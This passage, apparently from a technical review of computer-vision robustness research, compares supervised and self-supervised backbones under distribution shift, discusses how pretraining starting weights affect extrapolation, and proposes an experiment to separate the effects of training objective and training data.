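| Backbone | Training | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | labels | 27.1 | 32.3 | 49.0 |
| DeiT | labels | 23.3 | 25.0 | 37.7 |
| MoCo v3 | no labels | 22.3 | 22.9 | 36.2 |
| DINO | no labels | 20.1 | 20.9 | 33.7 |
| MAE | no labels | 27.2 | 20.0 | 29.0 |

The two supervised transformers differ from each other more than DeiT differs from MoCo v3 or DINO. DeiT's recipe uses heavy augmentation, and its accuracy barely moved when the brightness changed. Augmentation may therefore explain some of the robustness that seems to come from training without labels. MAE's small drops on the CIFAR datasets are misleading because its accuracy on clean images is so low. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it averaged 61.6%, against 71.5% for DeiT.

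The ranking reverses when the pretraining images are damaged. When CIFAR-10 images were damaged in five ways before pretraining, a supervised ResNet-18 lost 16.7% on average and four self-supervised ones lost 20.3% to 25.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, MoCo-v2 lost 28.0%, while the supervised network lost about 11.0% according to the eight entries in the paper's table (the text gives 6.65%). The researchers suspected that cropping a shuffled picture produces views with no consistent layout. When they cropped before shuffling, MoCo's drop on one kind of shuffling fell from 17.1% to 6.0%, about the same as the supervised network's 6.8%. So the weakness came from how the method depends on augmentation.

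Self-supervised pretraining was less sensitive than supervised pretraining to changes in the training images. When generated copies replaced CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.9% for MoCo-v2 and 7.7% for the supervised network. With a subset of ImageNet in which some classes had over a thousand images and others as few as five, the drops were 0.7% and 3.2%. But the supervised network was still far more accurate after the imbalanced pretraining, at 44.9% against 32.1% for MoCo-v2.

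### Comparisons at a similar scale

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) reports more than 1,500 training runs on public backbones. It scores each backbone on each task by how many standard deviations it is above or below the average, then averages these scores. Its tests under distribution shift include ImageNet-A, V2, R and Sketch, and classifying real objects after training on computer-generated ones.

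Supervised backbones trained on the larger ImageNet collection performed best overall, which Goldblum and colleagues attribute mainly to the amount of pretraining data. Among backbones pretrained on similar amounts of data, those trained without labels or with captions did better on classification, both in and out of distribution, while supervised ones did clearly better on detection and segmentation. When all backbones used the same transformer architecture, self-supervised ones beat those trained on standard ImageNet labels but lost to those trained on the larger collection's labels.

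Two of their results fit the data explanation less well. Among networks with under 30 million weights, a supervised ConvNeXt trained only on standard ImageNet came first and DINO's small transformer came third, so a better architecture can outweigh the advantage of training without labels. Also, the self-supervised method VICRegL had trained a ConvNeXt on the same larger collection as the overall winner, a supervised ConvNeXt, but the winner still beat all the self-supervised backbones on every task. Goldblum and colleagues say they could not make a precise like-for-like comparison because the checkpoints had received different amounts of tuning.

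*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) tests robustness to changes such as an object's pose, size and position. With linear probes, supervised models were slightly more robust than self-supervised ones on average, although the best self-supervised model was more robust than any supervised one. After fine-tuning, the supervised models' lead was much larger. Models trained on the larger ImageNet collection were substantially more robust than those trained on the standard one. Larger supervised sets usually have more detailed labels, so this difference isn't purely due to the number of images.

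### Changing only the loss

Comparisons of supervised and self-supervised backbones usually vary the augmentations and training length as well as the labels. Two 2026 papers compare self-supervised objectives with tighter controls.

*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* keeps the MoCo v3 recipe and replaces only its contrastive loss. The usual loss ranks the candidates for each image separately, whereas the new one, gSAP, ranks all the pairs in a batch in a single list. Suppose one image has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.6 to an unrelated image, and another has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. Each partner ranks first in its own list, but in the joint list the unrelated pair at 0.6 ranks above the true pair at 0.5, and gSAP penalises this.

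The table gives accuracy (%) for two sizes of transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The shifted score is the average over V2, R and Sketch.

| Network and test | ImageNet, usual loss | ImageNet, gSAP | Shifted, usual loss | Shifted, gSAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, linear probe | 73.2 | 73.5 | 38.2 | 39.7 |
| Small, nearest neighbours | 68.4 | 70.9 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Base, linear probe | 76.7 | 75.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
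| Base, nearest neighbours | 71.4 | 72.8 | 36.6 | 38.1 |

In three of the four rows, the loss that does better on ImageNet also does better under shift. The exception is the base network with a linear probe, where gSAP scores 1.1 points lower than the usual loss on ImageNet and the same under shift. With a linear probe, going from the small to the base network added 3.8 points under shift with the usual loss, more than changing the loss did for either network.

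The loss mattered much more for new fine-grained classes. With new probes on the small network's features, gSAP raised accuracy on car models from 33.3% to 48.3% and on birds from 64.4% to 76.4%, while ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. An objective can therefore improve features for some tasks without making an ImageNet head much more robust.

Wu and colleagues compare VISReg with older objectives on six datasets of textures, galaxies, aerial scenes, chest X-rays, eye scans and CT slices. Each dataset has its own head, so the comparison tests transfer to new domains, although they call the datasets out of distribution. All four backbones in the table are the same kind of transformer, each with 86 million weights and pretrained on ImageNet.

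| Objective | ImageNet | Average of the six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iBOT | 79.8 | 69.64 |
| DINO | 78.2 | 69.56 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 69.46 |
| VISReg | 75.7 | 70.19 |

VISReg comes last on ImageNet but first on average across the six distant-domain datasets. I wouldn't read much into the reversal, since the four averages are within 0.8 points of one another and Wu and colleagues report the best test accuracy over 13 learning rates. On the eye scans, the quarter-point gap between DINO and VISReg amounts to one image out of 400. The more useful finding is that the four-point range on ImageNet almost disappears on distant domains.

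A larger pretraining set made more difference. A VISReg transformer with about 300 million weights averaged 70.63% after pretraining on standard ImageNet and 72.94% after pretraining on the collection of 14 million images. The second run also processed nearly three times as many images, counting repeats, so longer training may explain part of the gain. A DINOv2 model of the same size, pretrained on a collection ten times the size, scored 72.93%. This tie could mean that VISReg uses images better, or that the extra images add little on these six datasets.

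### The argument for varied and selected data

Taori and colleagues found that the main models above the fitted line had trained on far more data, though not every large dataset helped. The cleanest evidence for the effect of data is Mayilvahanan and colleagues' CLIP experiment, where replacing some training photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. By comparison, the twelve ResNet-50 backbones trained on ImageNet differed by about nine points on ImageNet-R, and their training recipes varied as well as their losses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite the similar robustness of SimCLR and CLIP when trained on the same data, which suggests that the data matters more than the objective.

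The closest evidence for self-supervised models comes from tests of image selection. Oquab and colleagues found that DINOv2 did better on most benchmarks when trained on selected images than on unselected web images. In the DINOv3 version of the test, images chosen to resemble the benchmarks helped greatly on iNaturalist, but neither these nor a cluster-balanced set added more than two points on ObjectNet. Selection therefore helps most when it adds images like those in the test, so these gains are little evidence of better performance on unfamiliar images.

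Comparisons between finished models show bigger gaps but are harder to interpret. Web-DINO, trained on uncurated images, trails the similarly large DINOv3 by about 15 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and Franca trails DINOv2 by 16 points on Sketch. The data explanation predicts both gaps, but the training recipes also differ, and the image sizes used in pretraining may differ too. Siméoni and colleagues tested every model on enlarged images, which could have put a network trained mostly on small images at a disadvantage.

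DINOv3's large lead over DINOv2 on ObjectNet could come from its size, its training images or its modified objective, though the selection test suggests that choosing images well accounts for only a small part of the lead.

### What the starting weights can change

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ask when pretraining can help at all, whatever its objective or data. They begin with logistic regression, where the weights $w$ are one list of numbers, each input $x$ has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, and training minimises

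$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right)$$

Suppose the training inputs leave some directions unused. Let $W$ be the space they span and $W^\perp$ the directions at right angles to it. Suppose also that the loss has a minimum, which rules out classes that a line can separate perfectly. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent from the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

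$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The term $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on the training data. The other term is the component of the starting weights orthogonal to the span $W$ of the training inputs. Training never changes this component because the gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Within $W$, the loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point.

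For example, let every training input be $(1, 0)$, with three quarters of the labels positive. The best first weight is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, because it gives a probability of 75%. Training that starts from $(0, 0)$ ends at $(1.10, 0)$, and training that starts from $(5, 2)$ ends at $(1.10, 2)$. Both models give 75% for the training input. For the new input $(1, 1)$, the first gives 75% and the second 96%, and a model that started from $(5, -2)$ would give 29%. Pretraining therefore makes no difference inside the span of the training inputs, but it can help or hurt outside it.

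Kumar and colleagues explain feature distortion by the fact that gradient updates change the weights applied to the input only within the span of the training inputs. Their model also has a separate head, and changing the head affects predictions for every input, so fine-tuning can make predictions worse outside that span. Fine-tuning can't do this in a model with only one layer of weights.

The theorem is of little use for a linear probe on a large dataset, because the features of a million photographs almost certainly span the feature space, so the head's starting weights don't matter. It is only a guide for deep networks, which can fit the same photographs by using the animal or the background. Their starting weights may influence which one they use.

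### Tints, flips and sketches

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first tested the idea on 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 models pretrained on other data, with methods such as supervised learning and CLIP, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They measured effective robustness against a line fitted to the first group. On ImageNet-V2, none of the pretrained models exceeded 1.80 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion weights and was pretrained on two billion image-caption pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of them had much higher effective robustness.

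They built four distribution shifts from ImageNet, two in-support and two out-of-support. Tinting mixes each pixel with a colour at 25% strength.

| Shift | Training images | Shifted images | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading tint | half have a colour tied to their class, half a random colour | random colour | in-support |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes common, 500 rare | frequencies reversed | in-support |
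| New tint | no tint | random colour | out-of-support |
| Flip | upright | flipped top to bottom | out-of-support |

The baseline was a transformer trained from scratch and measured at different points in its training. The pretrained models were a CLIP transformer and AugReg, a supervised transformer, each fine-tuned in up to three ways. The pretrained models showed almost no effective robustness on the two in-support shifts, but substantial effective robustness on the two out-of-support shifts. LP-FT did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the in-support shifts.

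Pretraining can raise accuracy on both the familiar and the shifted images while effective robustness stays at zero. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, for instance, starting from ImageNet weights greatly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even though the training set contained all four combinations of bird and background.

The boundary between in-support and out-of-support shifts isn't sharp either. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 90% of the training images their class's tint, pretraining did provide some effective robustness. They suggest that random tints were so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, and that the pretrained model generalised better from the few examples of them.

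Neither backbone in these tests was self-supervised. The flip result in particular might depend on the training objective, because a matching method that used top-to-bottom flips as an augmentation would learn to ignore them, though most don't use them.

For natural shifts, they divided each shifted dataset in two, using the classifier that separates original from shifted images. If the classifier gives image $x$ a probability $p(\text{ref}\mid x)$ of coming from ImageNet, then

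$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\text{ref}\mid x)}{p(\text{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}$$

Images with a ratio below 0.2 count as out-of-support. For Sketch, the classifier was trained on about twice as many ImageNet photographs as sketches, so this cut-off corresponds to a probability of roughly 28%. Only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R were in-support.

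On both datasets, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images. This remained true after the researchers reweighted the images so that both groups were equally hard for the models trained from scratch. The in-support estimate is rough because it is based on 162 sketches.

ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The classifier put 8,080 of the dataset's 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, and pretraining barely helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that V2 looks like ImageNet and may contain harder photographs. That's plausible, but then an out-of-support label doesn't predict a gain from pretraining. A classifier can tell two datasets apart by small differences unrelated to recognising objects.

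### Sixty-four photographs

If pretraining enables a model to extrapolate, the labelled set mainly needs to be free of misleading cues and may not need to be large or varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a person has blond hair. In the dataset, 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, so a model can use gender as a shortcut.

In one experiment, researchers took photographs of women only and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, keeping every pixel outside the hair unchanged. Age, face and hairstyle therefore do not predict hair colour in these pairs. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave both high accuracy and high worst-group accuracy, although the set contained no men. Fine-tuning the same model on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the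 edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more images to approach the same accuracy and generalised less well to men.

Balancing blond and non-blond women without editing also worked, though less well. A user with only 64 photographs might not match these results, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging over 32 sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

They also combined the two remedies on FMoW, where models must handle later years and do well in every region. CLIP pretraining and retraining the last layer on region-balanced data each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more. They mostly corrected errors on different images. The retraining used labelled images from the OOD validation set, so part of its gain probably came from correcting something like the head bias Shi and colleagues described.

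Pretraining can also introduce new weaknesses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Salman and colleagues in which a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, while a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was mostly unaffected by them. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

### An experiment that would separate the two claims

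Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule applies to starting weights from any source, so it can't show whether the objective or the data made those weights useful. That would take an experiment that varies both. It could use two pretraining sets of equal size from ImageNet's larger labelled collection, one of photographs only and the other with some photographs replaced by drawings and paintings of the same classes. The same architecture would be trained separately on each set with labels, with a matching objective and with masked prediction, using the same augmentations where possible. Each backbone would then be given a head trained on the same ImageNet photographs and tested on renditions.

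If the objective makes features robust, then among backbones trained without drawings, the self-supervised ones should beat the supervised one after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy. If the data matter more, adding drawings to the training set should improve all three backbones by much more than they differ from one another.

Several studies cover part of this design. The CLIP experiment varies the drawings with a fixed objective, and the gSAP comparison varies the loss on the same images. Kotar and colleagues came closest, with several self-supervised methods and four kinds of pretraining image, but they tested transfer to new tasks and had only one supervised encoder.

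Compute is not a serious obstacle. Wu and colleagues' run on 14 million images took about 2,720 GPU-hours, so training with three objectives on two image sets, with three repeats of each combination, would take roughly 49,000. Goldblum and colleagues used 127,000 GPU-hours, on somewhat slower hardware, to compare existing backbones.
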